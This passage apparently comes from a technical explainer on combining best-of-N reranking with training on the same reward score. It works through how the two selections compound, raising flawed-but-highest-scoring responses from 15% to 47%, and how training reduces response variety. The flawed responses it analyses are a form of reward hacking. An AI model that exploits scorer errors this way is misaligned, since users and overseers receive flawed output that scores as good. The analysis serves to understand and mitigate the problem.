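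Ranking by the score that the generator was trained on is riskier, because the selection in training and the selection in reranking multiply. Picking the best of four responses from a model that perfectly imitates best-of-16 is equivalent to best-of-64. In the earlier example where 1% of responses were flawed but scored highest, quality peaked at about eight candidates. The trained model alone would return a flawed response 15% of the time, and adding best-of-4 would raise this to 47%. A team that tuned each part separately would not have tested the two combined.

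Training can also make most responses to a prompt nearly identical, so that drawing 16 takes as much compute as before but offers few real alternatives. A team that combines the two methods should therefore train gently enough to keep some variety, rank with a scorer whose errors differ from the training scorer's, and choose N again after every round of training.
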